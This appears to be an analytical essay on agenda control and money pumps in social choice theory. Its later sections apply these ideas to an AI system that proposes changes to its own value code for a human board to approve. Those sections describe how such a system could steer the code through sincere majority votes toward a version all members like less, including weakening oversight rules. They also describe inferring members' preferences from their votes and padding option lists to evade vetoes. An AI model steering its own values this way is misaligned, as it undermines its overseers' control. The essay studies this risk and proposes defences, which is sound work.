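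Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same questions again. For each set of answers, they found the line that fits the rankings of the most participants and recorded the share it fits. In Condorcet's three-voter example, the share is two-thirds, because whichever option goes in the middle, one voter ranks it last.

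The share rose after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received less public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. People who had already heard the arguments many times probably had a settled view before they arrived.

The study is the most direct evidence that discussion can reduce the opportunity for agenda control. But it concerns carefully moderated events with balanced information, which few legislatures or committees can match, and it measures agreement over a fixed list of options. Participants who agree on how to order those options along a line may still disagree about a new proposal that combines the issue with another one. A setter who can draft proposals could exploit that disagreement unless members can discuss each new proposal before voting on it.

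## When one person approves each change

In all the examples so far, different majorities pass different proposals. When one person approves each change, the agenda setter has no majorities to combine. Suppose the approver's preferences are complete (he can rank any two options), transitive (if he prefers b to a and c to b, he prefers c to a) and fixed. He accepts a proposal only if he prefers it to the default.

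If one person accepts d₁ in place of d₀, then d₂ in place of d₁, and so on up to dₖ, he prefers each option to the one before it. By transitivity he prefers dₖ to d₀, so he cannot end up back at d₀ or with an option he likes less than d₀.

The setter also gains nothing from making many proposals, because he would accept dₖ directly in place of d₀.

Completeness matters if the person also approves changes he merely has no objection to. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example with a free trip to Austin, a free trip to Boston, and the same Boston trip for $1. Someone with no preference between Austin and either Boston trip could swap free Boston for Austin, and then Austin for the $1 Boston trip.

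### Better on most criteria

People often compare options on several criteria and choose the one that is better on most of them, which makes one person behave like a committee. Ranking the four flats below by rent, commute and size gives the same three rankings as those of voters 1, 2 and 3 in the four-option example.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| z (current) | 900 | 30 minutes | 55 m² |
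| y | 1,200 | 25 minutes | 60 m² |
| x | 1,100 | 20 minutes | 45 m² |
| w | 1,000 | 35 minutes | 50 m² |

A letting agent offers the tenant y, then x, then w. He accepts y for its shorter commute and larger size, x for its lower rent and shorter commute, and w for its lower rent and larger size. After these three approvals, he has a flat that is more expensive, has a longer commute and is smaller than the one he left.

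Counting criteria ignores how much better or worse an option is on each. Combining those differences into a single score for each option always gives a transitive ranking. If the tenant valued a minute of commuting at 10 a month and a square metre at 20, z would have the best score and he would reject y at once.

Requiring each change to be better on more than a bare majority of criteria helps little. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a cycle of 100 options ranked on 100 criteria, in which each option is better than the one before it on 99 of them. After 99 approvals, the approver has an option that is worse than the original on 99 criteria. He can avoid this by accepting only changes that are worse on no criterion, but he would then reject most useful changes too.

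Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, argue that such cycles are limited when options are points in a space. They treat a person as having several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, and assume that he prefers whichever option is closer to most of them. His "shell" is the counterpart of a committee's yolk. If the shell has radius r, he prefers any option that is more than 2r closer to the shell's centre than the alternative. Three options at the corners of an equilateral triangle can form a cycle only if the triangle's centre is within 2r of the shell's centre.

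Feld and Grofman expect most people's shells to be small, though they do not measure any. Even a small shell allows a long series of approvals, because McKelvey's theorem applies to perspectives as it does to voters. A mayor whose three perspectives sat at the corners of the budget triangle would accept all four of the setter's proposals. If the triangle's sides were a tenth as long, the setter would need at least 35 approvals to move the budget 4 million from the centre. The mayor's choices are thus "nearly transitive" when the options are far apart, but a patient setter need not offer him such choices.

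### Differences too small to notice

A person may also fail to notice small differences. In 1956 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, introduced the semiorder to describe such preferences. Each option has a value, and the person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than some threshold. Otherwise he is indifferent.

When options are valued on a single scale, the outcome depends on how the approver treats changes too small for him to notice. If he approves only noticeable improvements, every approval raises the value by more than his threshold, so no sequence of proposals can lower it. If he approves anything that seems no worse and his threshold is 1, ten proposals that each lower the value by 0.9 will all pass and lower it by 9 in total.

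A person who judges by more than one criterion can end up with something he likes less than what he started with, even if he accepts only changes he definitely prefers. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When cups taste the same, he prefers the one with less sugar. He can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three. If someone offers him two lumps instead of three, and then one instead of two, he will accept both times and end up with a cup he likes less than his first.

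Rabinowicz discusses a similar case about a lawn. Each walk across it saves time and does no visible damage, so each seems worthwhile, but enough walks ruin the grass. The walkers may care far more about the lawn than about the time they save.

Unnoticed losses can also harm a person who accepts only changes that seem worse on no criterion. Suppose a manager rates a service on speed, accuracy and courtesy, and cannot notice a difference of less than 1 point. The first proposal raises speed by 1.1 and lowers the other two by 0.9 each. The second does the same for accuracy, and the third for courtesy. Each proposal seems to improve one rating and lower none, yet after three of them every rating is 0.7 lower. After six, every rating is 1.4 lower, and the manager would notice that the original was better on all three criteria if he saw it again.

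### Do people really choose in cycles?

Amos Tversky tested this in 1969 with five gambles, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Eight students chose between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other choices in between so that they would not repeat remembered answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring the gamble chosen more than half the time, and concluded that some students' preferences ran in cycles.

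Tversky's evidence has not held up well. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober review the dispute in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity was statistically significant under the correct test. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again favoured Tversky, but it did not consider that a student's ranking might change from one moment to the next.

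Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate that possibility with a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks them A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her choices look cyclical, although her ranking on any given day is consistent.

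The explanation is testable because it rules out some patterns. Anyone with a consistent ranking who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. So the share of choices for A over B, plus the share for B over C, minus the share for A over C, cannot exceed 1. The professor's shares give exactly 1. Shares of 90%, 90% and 70% would give 1.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 107 data sets that pooled choices from many people. Twelve broke the limits, but only four by a statistically significant margin, about as many as chance would produce. Pooled data could still hide a few people with real cycles. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, but *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that more recent ones did not find his pattern.

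These studies do not show that a single approver is safe. Researchers showed people gambles chosen in advance, but a setter can write options to fit how a particular person compares them. The professor's rankings are consistent, yet a setter who knows what day it is can still exploit her easily.

### Judgments that depend on what came before

An approver's opinion of a proposal can also depend on what he has just seen. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025) studied evaluators who were assigned candidates almost at random and found that they rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, cite this as the closest evidence for their model of such effects.

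In the model, a person sees options one at a time. He approves an option only if he finds it acceptable and likes it better than everything he has seen before, and he cannot withdraw an approval. Suppose he ranks three acceptable options x, y, z from best to worst. If he sees x first, he approves only x. If he sees them in the order z, x, y, he approves z and x but not y, although he prefers y to z. If he sees them from worst to best, he approves all three. By choosing the order, the setter can get him to approve any set of acceptable options that includes his favourite.

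The order in which voters see the options can change a group's decision. Suppose two of five voters prefer project a to project b, three prefer b to a, and all of them find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, each voter approves only that project, and b wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees a first, all five approve a and only the three who prefer b go on to approve it, so a wins by five approvals to three.

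Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a voting rule anchor-proof if its result never depends on the order in which voters see the options. They prove that the only anchor-proof rules are those that give the same result for all ballots. Under any other rule, there is some case in which changing one voter's ballot changes the result, and that voter could have preferences that lead them to cast either ballot, depending on the order. Under rules that respect unanimous approval, a setter who knows nothing about the voters cannot safely exploit this, but even limited knowledge of what the voters find acceptable can be enough.

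This kind of anchoring does no harm if each accepted option replaces the last, because the approver accepts only options he likes better than all the earlier ones. The risk is greater if he compares each proposal with the previous proposal instead of the default. After rejecting a cut of 5 million, he might accept a cut of 2 million that he would have refused on its own.

### The money pump

Philosophers disagree about whether cyclical preferences are a mistake or merely a misfortune. The standard argument that they are a mistake is the money pump. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces this argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

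Their example, as Gustafsson retells it, involves three job contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A because $1,000 is too much to give up. He starts with A, and the dean lets him swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, taking a $20 bribe each time. He ends up with A again and is $60 poorer.

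Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a person who sees what is coming can refuse to trade. Backward induction shows which trades he would refuse. Suppose the last swap costs $20 and the others are free. The candidate would accept the last swap, since he prefers A less $20 to B. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him with A less $20, and he refuses it because he prefers C. The first swap is then a choice between A, his original contract, and C. He prefers C, so he accepts the swap and stops there. If he foresees the whole sequence and a refusal ends it, he never finishes with anything he likes less than what he had.

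Even on this reply, a person who judges each trade on its own is exploitable. The reply also works only if the dean gives up after one refusal.

### A pump for people who look ahead

Rabinowicz found in 1997 that foresight does not always protect a person from a persistent exploiter. Suppose the dean makes three offers, one a day, and repeats any offer that the candidate refuses. The result then depends only on how many offers the candidate accepts. Accepting none leaves him with A, one gives him C, two give him B, and three give him A less $20. He prefers each of these results to the one before.

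On the last day he accepts whatever the dean offers. On the second day he knows this, so he accepts then too, because refusing would leave him one swap behind, with a result he likes less. The same reasoning applies on the first day. He therefore accepts all three offers and knowingly pays $20 to end up with the contract he started with. The argument works for any number of days, as long as the payments never reverse his preferences.

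Critics of backward induction object that it assumes the candidate would still trust his own judgment after making a move that is irrational by that method. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* with a pump in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers B, and if he refuses again, C. He would take C over A on the last offer, so he would take B over C on the second. The first offer is therefore a choice between A less $20 and B, and he pays to keep A.

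This is the successive procedure with a single voter. The dean lists the options on a preference path in reverse, as the setter did in the four-option example to get a group that looked ahead to accept w in its first vote. If the candidate would always pay one more cent for the next option in his cycle, the dean can use a long enough list to get more than a million dollars from him. Foresight can also make a person miss a gain. In Rabinowicz (2001), *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, a person refuses the first of a series of trades that would have brought back his original option with extra money.

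Gustafsson concludes that cyclical preferences are irrational, though he concedes that paying the $20 is reasonable for someone who has them. Rabinowicz accepts that such a person is exploitable but denies that this alone makes him irrational. The candidate may have good reasons for each of his three comparisons, and the dean's ability to profit from them does not remove those reasons.

### Sticking to a plan

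Edward McClennen proposes resolute choice, which means adopting a plan at the start and carrying it out. The candidate plans to refuse every offer and so keeps A without paying. To pick a plan, he must be able to choose from all the possible results at once, even though they form a cycle. One method is to rule out covered options. A covers A less $20 because he prefers A to A less $20 and to everything he prefers A less $20 to. The method therefore rules out any plan that leaves him with A less $20.

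The difficulty comes on the third day, when the dean offers C in place of A and the candidate prefers C. Gustafsson distinguishes several accounts of why he would refuse, and rejects them all:

- If he refuses while still preferring C, he is choosing against his own judgment of everything he cares about.
- If adopting the plan made him prefer A, he escaped by giving up his cyclical preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them.
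- If the plan left him unable to accept, he had a way to bind himself that the original problem did not include.
- If he values keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is unclear why a past decision should matter once the reasons for it have gone.

Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness. He regards it as a form of self-control that people have in varying degrees and can train, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. His compromise is to choose only among plans that one expects to carry out. McClennen's position also has a drawback for anyone who approves changes one at a time, because a resolute approver has to turn down some changes that he would accept if he looked only at the proposal and the current default.

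### Preferences that change along the way

Gustafsson assumes that preferences stay the same throughout. If they change between approvals, a setter can exploit someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment. The professor with three meeting places will pay a small fee on Wednesday to move a booking from A to B, and another on Friday to move it back.

Rabinowicz compares a person over time to a married couple who share their property but decide separately. The wife ranks three goods y, x, z from best to worst, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can sell the wife y for x, the husband z for y, and the wife x for z, taking a fee each time, though neither spouse has cyclical preferences.

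Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that changes of belief have the same effect. In Rabinowicz's version, a man fears he will become too sceptical about a claim. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he will later rate it as only 50% likely, and that if he does, its true probability will be 75%. A bookmaker sells him a ticket for 15 that pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if he doesn't become sceptical. He also pays 1 for a side bet that returns 5 if he does become sceptical. If he becomes sceptical, he sells the ticket back for 10, losing 5 on it and gaining 4 on the side bet. If he doesn't, he loses the 1 he paid for the side bet. He considers each deal fair when he makes it, but he is certain to lose 1.

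Refusing the early bets does not help the bettor if the bookmaker will make the last offer anyway, because the bettor's later self will accept it. Rabinowicz uses the case to support his view that being exploitable does not make a person irrational, since someone who expects his judgment to deteriorate is right not to trust his later beliefs.

An approver's preferences may also change because of what he has approved. Growing used to each change is not enough to lead him far from his original ideal. Suppose he prefers options closer to his ideal point, and after each approval his ideal moves partway straight toward the new default. Consider the sum of the distance from the default to his current ideal and the distance from his current ideal to his original one. An approval cannot increase the first distance. When his ideal then moves, the first distance shrinks by at least as much as the second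 grows. The sum never rises, so the default never gets farther from his original ideal than it was at the start.

The result is very different if his ideal moves past what he has approved. Suppose spending is 10 million, his ideal is 12 million, and after each approval he wants 2 million more than the new level. He first accepts just under 14 million, then wants nearly 16 million and accepts just under 18 million. After ten approvals spending is nearly 50 million, although at the start he would have rejected anything above 14 million.

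He could have resolved at the start never to go above 14 million. But when the second proposal arrives, he wants 16, and the plan was based on an ideal he no longer has. On Rabinowicz's view, whether a decision is rational depends on the person's beliefs and values when he makes it, so he has no reason to keep to the plan unless he still cares about having made the plan.

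## When an AI system chooses the order of value changes

Some AI developers publish documents that describe how they want their systems to behave, and they revise them occasionally. AI systems already help write the revisions, but people still decide which ones to consider. A more capable system could make that choice too, leaving people to approve or reject each revision.

Suppose a company trains each new version of its AI system on a written code of values. The system proposes changes to the code one at a time, and a board of people votes on each. The options are all the possible versions of the code, the default is the version in force, and the board members are the approvers. The system has no vote, but it is the agenda setter if nobody else can propose changes. The same description fits a code that several organisations share, with one approver from each.

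In the theorems' sense, a system has a favourite outcome if its proposals lean consistently toward some versions of the code, whether or not it wants anything the way a person does.

Suppose the code fixes how many times a day a person must check the system's work and for how many months the company must keep records of it. Member 1 wants 4 checks and 4 months, member 2 wants 6 checks and 4 months, and member 3 wants 5 checks and 5.7 months. The code now requires 5 checks and 4.6 months. If each member cares as much about one daily check as about one month of records, the members' positions form the same triangle as the budget committee's three ideal budgets, so the same arithmetic applies.

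Each of the same four proposals therefore passes by two votes to one. They change the code to 5 checks and 3.4 months, then to 7 and 4.6, then to 3 and 6.9, and finally to 3 and 1.1. No member wanted fewer than four checks or fewer than four months, and all three prefer the original version to the final one.

### How well the theorem's conditions fit

McKelvey's theorem applies when there are at least two issues and no option is unbeatable. A written code of values easily meets the first condition. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, runs to 84 pages and covers honesty, helpfulness, human oversight, the wellbeing of users and much else. Opinions on so many issues are very unlikely to balance exactly around one point, so almost any such code would lose a majority vote to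 some other version.

The condition that voters act on very small differences is harder to meet. In the example, each vote brings the code closer to any winning member's ideal by at most the equivalent of seven hours of record-keeping, and real reviewers probably ignore gains that small.

Sincere voting is plausible when approvers see one proposal at a time, because a reviewer who receives a single edit can look ahead only if she knows what the system would propose next. Even looking ahead would not always protect the board. An agenda setter that adapts to each vote can often still get the outcome it wants when three or more issues are open.

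The theorems assume that the setter's preferences stay fixed. That assumption fails here because, unlike in a parliament, each approved change goes into the training of the next setter. If training worked perfectly, every new version of the system would prefer the code in force to all others and would have nothing to propose. With retraining after every vote, the sequence would then stop at 5 checks and 3.4 months.

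Steering across several versions of a system therefore requires a bias that survives retraining. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why that is possible. The company's released models do not fully match the Model Spec, its written framework for how they should behave. Training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. If the board takes several votes between two rounds of training, the same system sets the agenda throughout, so no bias has to survive retraining.

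### Predicting what people will approve

The setter must also know which proposals will pass. Ordinary training gives a system some practice at predicting what people will approve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers human raters prefer, then train the system to give answers that score well. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) connects this method with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. The skill may carry over poorly to a board, which is a few particular people judging rules rather than many raters judging answers.

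The system could learn more about the approvers' ideals from their votes. If approvers have Euclidean preferences and vote sincerely, each vote shows which side of the line halfway between the proposal and the default an approver's ideal is on. Ten well-chosen votes could locate one approver's ideal on one issue to within a thousandth of the original range. Doing this for three approvers on two issues would take at most 60 such votes.

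A consultation could provide similar information without any votes. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. Developers have good reasons to ask people for their views, but an agenda setter with access to the answers would know a lot about which changes would pass.

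A wrong guess does little to hinder the system, because a failed proposal leaves the default in force and the system can try another. If each attempt had a 60% chance of passing, the four changes in the example would take between six and seven votes on average. Wrong guesses become a serious obstacle only if the board limits the number of votes or grows suspicious after several failures.

Approvers' preferences may be too unsettled to predict well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's answers change with the wording and order of questions, and that people often value an option more once they have chosen it. The effect of choosing is strongest when the original preference was weak or uncertain, as it may be on unfamiliar questions about AI values. Unsettled preferences also make approvers easier to lead, because the setter controls both the wording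 and the order of the questions.

This evidence also suggests that one safeguard in the example, a vote to restore the original code, may fail. All three members would support it if their preferences had stayed the same, but they might not if they have come to like what they approved.

None of these findings measures how accurately a current system can forecast a particular board's votes. Accuracy matters most for large jumps across the centre of opinion, because they pass by thin margins. A system trying to move an extreme code closer to the centre can succeed with much rougher estimates.

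### Cheap drafts and long documents

A system can write a proposal with almost no effort, so the approvers' time limits how fast the code can change. Suppose 25 approvers have opinions scattered over the 10-by-10 square and accept no change longer than 1 unit. Moving the code from the middle to a corner then takes at least 38 votes, which is just over three years at one vote a month and about four months at ten. With around a thousand approvers, the minimum is 143 votes, or about twelve years at one a month and just over 14 months at ten.

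Faster approval thus removes much of the protection that small steps and large groups provide. The temptation to speed up is strong because, as Niu points out, approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it.

Long documents also make bundling easy. If the board votes on a whole new edition, the system can combine a popular change with one that would fail by itself, as the agenda setter did when she added parks to the budget. Requiring a large majority helps little when many issues are open. With twenty issues, Greenberg's result guarantees an unbeatable version only if the quota is above 95%, so a board of nine would need unanimity for that guarantee.

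### Whether a release date works as a deadline

An agenda setter facing approvers who look ahead benefits from a known last round. The release of a new model doesn't provide one. Although the developer must settle the code before training on it, a change that misses one release can go into the next. Current codes have no final version. Askell and colleagues call theirs "a perpetual work in progress", and OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do.

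An open-ended process should therefore limit what the system can get from approvers who look ahead, but it does nothing for sincere ones.

A release date is more like a real deadline if the edition of the code in force that day governs the model for as long as people use it. Each model would then be a separate decision with its own last round before release. A developer could remove most of the agenda setter's advantage by letting the board amend the code and retrain the model after release.

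### Who drafts the options today

People lead the drafting at both companies. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's constitution, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and led the revision of a draft from autumn 2025. The published author list also includes "several Claude models", which commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text for the human authors. Askell and colleagues would like more formal ways of collecting the models' views, and want to know if a model disagrees with the document after reflection.

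The constitution gives its highest priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. An AI system that helped revise the constitution could therefore help rewrite the rule that keeps people in charge of revisions.

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. Dozens of people have contributed text. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely. If so, their opinions are probably close together and the yolk is small. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits outside feedback and the company's own research for an earlier update.

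As the two companies describe them, neither process is a series of majority votes on proposals from a single source. An AI system that writes first drafts has some influence over wording, but people choose what to ask for and can rewrite the result. The theorems would fit much better if a developer let its model screen all the suggestions and approvers saw only the ones it selected.

Publishing the constitution gives some protection, since anyone with two editions can compare them and ask which is better. The comparison matters because Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as the final authority on how the company's models should behave, and the company uses it at various stages of training.

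The written text is only part of what shapes a system's values. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists other points where the public could have a say, including the choice of training data, labels, model architecture and training objectives. A small number of people now make most of these choices. A board that votes only on the code leaves them all to others and never considers the first decision on the paper's list, which is whether to use an AI system for the task at all.

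### RAND's model of lost agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, count agenda control among three ways in which AI can reduce people's power to shape collective decisions. They wrote the report for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, and distinguish:

- human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a role in decisions;
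- AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and change the make-up of the groups that decide;
- AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options a system had excluded.

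The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a choice whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

Any two members of the three-member board can decide a vote, so there are three minimal coalitions of two members each. If the company replaced member 3 with an AI system, two of those coalitions would include it, and the measures would reflect the change.

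If the system only chooses the proposals, counting the board's votes does not reveal its influence. There are still three minimal coalitions of two people each, even though the code has moved to a version that all three members like less. Detecting agenda control requires measuring who can bring about each outcome under the whole procedure, including the choice of proposals. By this measure, the system alone determines the result of the four votes, as long as members vote sincerely.

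In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux treat this state as irreversible and suggest tracking how far away it is. The number of coalitions is not enough to identify a loss of human control, and who belongs to them matters more. A board that requires unanimity, for example, also has just one minimal coalition, made up of all its members.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. AI systems in control would have to give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems from many connected decisions would be costly and complex.

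The report recommends testing how AI systems affect human decision-making and setting minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. It also recommends tracking the make-up of deciding groups over time and checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. RAND is developing "agency audits" along these lines.

A minimum level of participation would change nothing in the board's case, because people already cast every vote. The check on reversibility is more useful. For example, the board could test once a year whether its members can still draft, propose and adopt a code without the system's help.

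Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret when a system picks proposals because they will pass. In the example, the board rejects none of the four proposals, and it might also reject none from a well-informed system that was trying to help.

### Signing what others have prepared

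Niu finds the same pattern in imperial China, where emperors held final authority but relied on officials to select and prepare documents. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors bypassed the slow civil service by using palace eunuchs to send military orders. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports first and delay others. This let them choose which problems the emperor treated as urgent, sometimes without falsifying anything.

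Niu expects similar shifts where AI systems retrieve records, rank them and draft decisions. The person who signs a decision remains responsible for it, but much of the practical power moves to whoever prepares the documents. Niu tests a related prediction with data on several countries from 2016 to 2024. With growth in the AI sector held constant, fewer AI failures became public in countries with more capable and more digital administrations.

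Such administrations may be dealing with failures privately, or they may have fewer. The result concerns publicly recorded incidents, not agendas, and Niu presents it only as a check on whether the idea is plausible. Niu's proposed remedies apply more directly to agendas. Organisations would log what a system retrieved and left out, slow down approval, and give people formal ways to object.

Human influence could also shrink without any AI system aiming at a particular outcome. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation. Competition would push organisations to replace people with AI, and those that kept strict human oversight would fall behind. On this account, a board could let an AI system set its agenda because it had too little time to do so itself.

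Every rule that slows the board down also gives the company a reason to abandon that rule. The voting theorems don't account for this drawback, though the argument for it is theoretical.

### A fixed standard instead of the latest version

The steering in the example works because members compare each proposal only with the version before it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of approval, in which each person states how much she likes every option and which ones she finds acceptable. It identifies three reasons for a group to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

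A group can require a fixed share of its members to find an option acceptable. Dong and colleagues prove that only this kind of rule meets four conditions together: it judges each option independently of the others, treats all voters alike, treats two options alike if every voter values them equally, and never withdraws consent because one more person accepts an option.

Suppose each board member accepts any code within 1.5 units of her ideal, and a change needs two members to accept it. The system's first proposal passes. The second, with 7 checks and 4.6 months, fails because only member 2 finds it acceptable. The code can never leave the area that at least two members accept, however many votes follow. This protection lasts only as long as the members' standards do not change, and the research that Kanwal and Tran review gives some reason to doubt that they would stay the same.

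For the second reason, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule by Hervé Moulin that gives each coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition can block an option if all its members rank a large enough share of the options above it. For a coalition of one-third of the voters, that share must be more than two-thirds.

If each voter in the four-option example finds her last choice unacceptable, voter 1 blocks y, voter 2 blocks w, and voter 3 blocks x. Only z remains, so the setter cannot move the group.

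A system that writes the options can get around this veto. Suppose it adds four versions of the code that everyone ranks below w, x, y and z. Voter 2 now ranks only three of eight options above w and can no longer block it alone. The group can block w only if all three voters find it unacceptable. A veto based on shares of the options therefore works only if the system cannot pad the list.

The third reason would exclude w if everyone accepted z and someone did not accept w, but only if z is still on the list after the group has moved away from it.

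### Why a system might not steer

The theorems prove that a path exists, but a system need not follow it. If its proposals did not consistently favour one direction, it would not move the code toward any particular version. Random proposals might even help when a code is far from the centre of the board's opinion, because nearly every proposal that can pass would bring the code closer to that centre.

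An AI system also has little room to steer approvers who largely agree, as the staff of one company may. But the centre of their opinion may be far from that of the people the system affects. A large and varied panel can have a small yolk and still represent people broadly, provided its members do not split into a few solid camps.

People who can make their own proposals can undo the damage. Any board member could propose the original code after the fourth vote and win unanimously, but she would first have to notice the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institution, suggests that AI agents could help citizens by detecting manipulation and acting as their advocates. It also insists that agenda-setting is a core democratic function that people cannot hand over without undermining what makes it worthwhile. If every member's assistant ran on the same model as the agenda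 setter, the members' proposals might all be biased in the same direction.

### Why a lean could be enough

A system can steer the outcome without any long-term plan. In the four-option example, if voters are sincere, it would get its favourite by proposing, in each round, the option it ranks highest among those that would pass. Its ranking could come from an accidental effect of training that nobody at the company noticed, such as a slight preference for fewer checks.

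The system can steer the outcome without lying or persuading anyone. It can describe every change accurately, and the members who vote for each change prefer it to the version in force. Training a system to be honest therefore does not rule out steering. Being open about its aims may not rule it out either, because the voters in Ali and colleagues' model know exactly what the agenda setter wants and often cannot stop her.

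The objections are strongest when people choose which proposals to consider, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI today. They are weaker if an AI system selects the proposals, the board votes often, and nobody compares the latest version with an old one. A company could create all three conditions by trying to save its reviewers time.

### Rules for the board

The best rules prevent steering while blocking few good changes. A final vote between the end result and the original code does this well. In the example, members would unanimously reject 3 checks and 1.1 months, but any reform that a majority prefers to the original would pass. Letting members propose changes gives them another way to make the same correction.

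To stop small revisions from adding up, the board could compare each new edition with one from two years earlier as well as with the latest. But the older edition may lack rules for abilities the system has gained since, which would make the comparison less meaningful.

The system should also not be able to propose changes to the voting rules. Otherwise it could bundle a weaker safeguard with a popular change.

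| Rule | What it would limit here | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final vote between the result and the original code | The code could move at most one majority step from the original, and never to a version that a majority likes less | A flawed original would survive if fixing it helped only a minority |
| Members can make their own proposals | The system would lose its monopoly, and members could restore an earlier version | Meetings would take longer, and members might rely on the same system to draft |
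| Separate votes on clauses that the board has defined in advance | The system could not use a popular change to carry an unpopular one | Changes that work only together could fail, such as fewer checks in return for fuller records |
| Twelve changes a year of at most 1 unit each | A board of 25 starting from its centre could move at most about 4 units in one year and 8 in four | The board could not quickly repair a serious fault that needs a large rewrite |
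| Minimum improvement before a member votes for a change | Proposals that pass by tiny margins would fail | Small corrections would fail too, even if many of them together would be valuable |
| Larger majority | Fewer proposals would pass, but with twenty issues only a quota above 95% would be sure to leave some version unbeatable | One or two members could keep a harmful clause in force |
| Fixed standard of what each member finds acceptable | The code would stay within the area that enough members accept | An improvement to a very bad code would fail if the result was still not acceptable |
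| Published list of amendments, with the current code voted on last | The system could not adapt to earlier votes, and the result would have to beat the current code directly | The board could not respond to an incident that happened after publication |
| Log of the options that the system considered and left out | Approvers could find missing options and propose them | Someone would have to read the log and check that it was complete |
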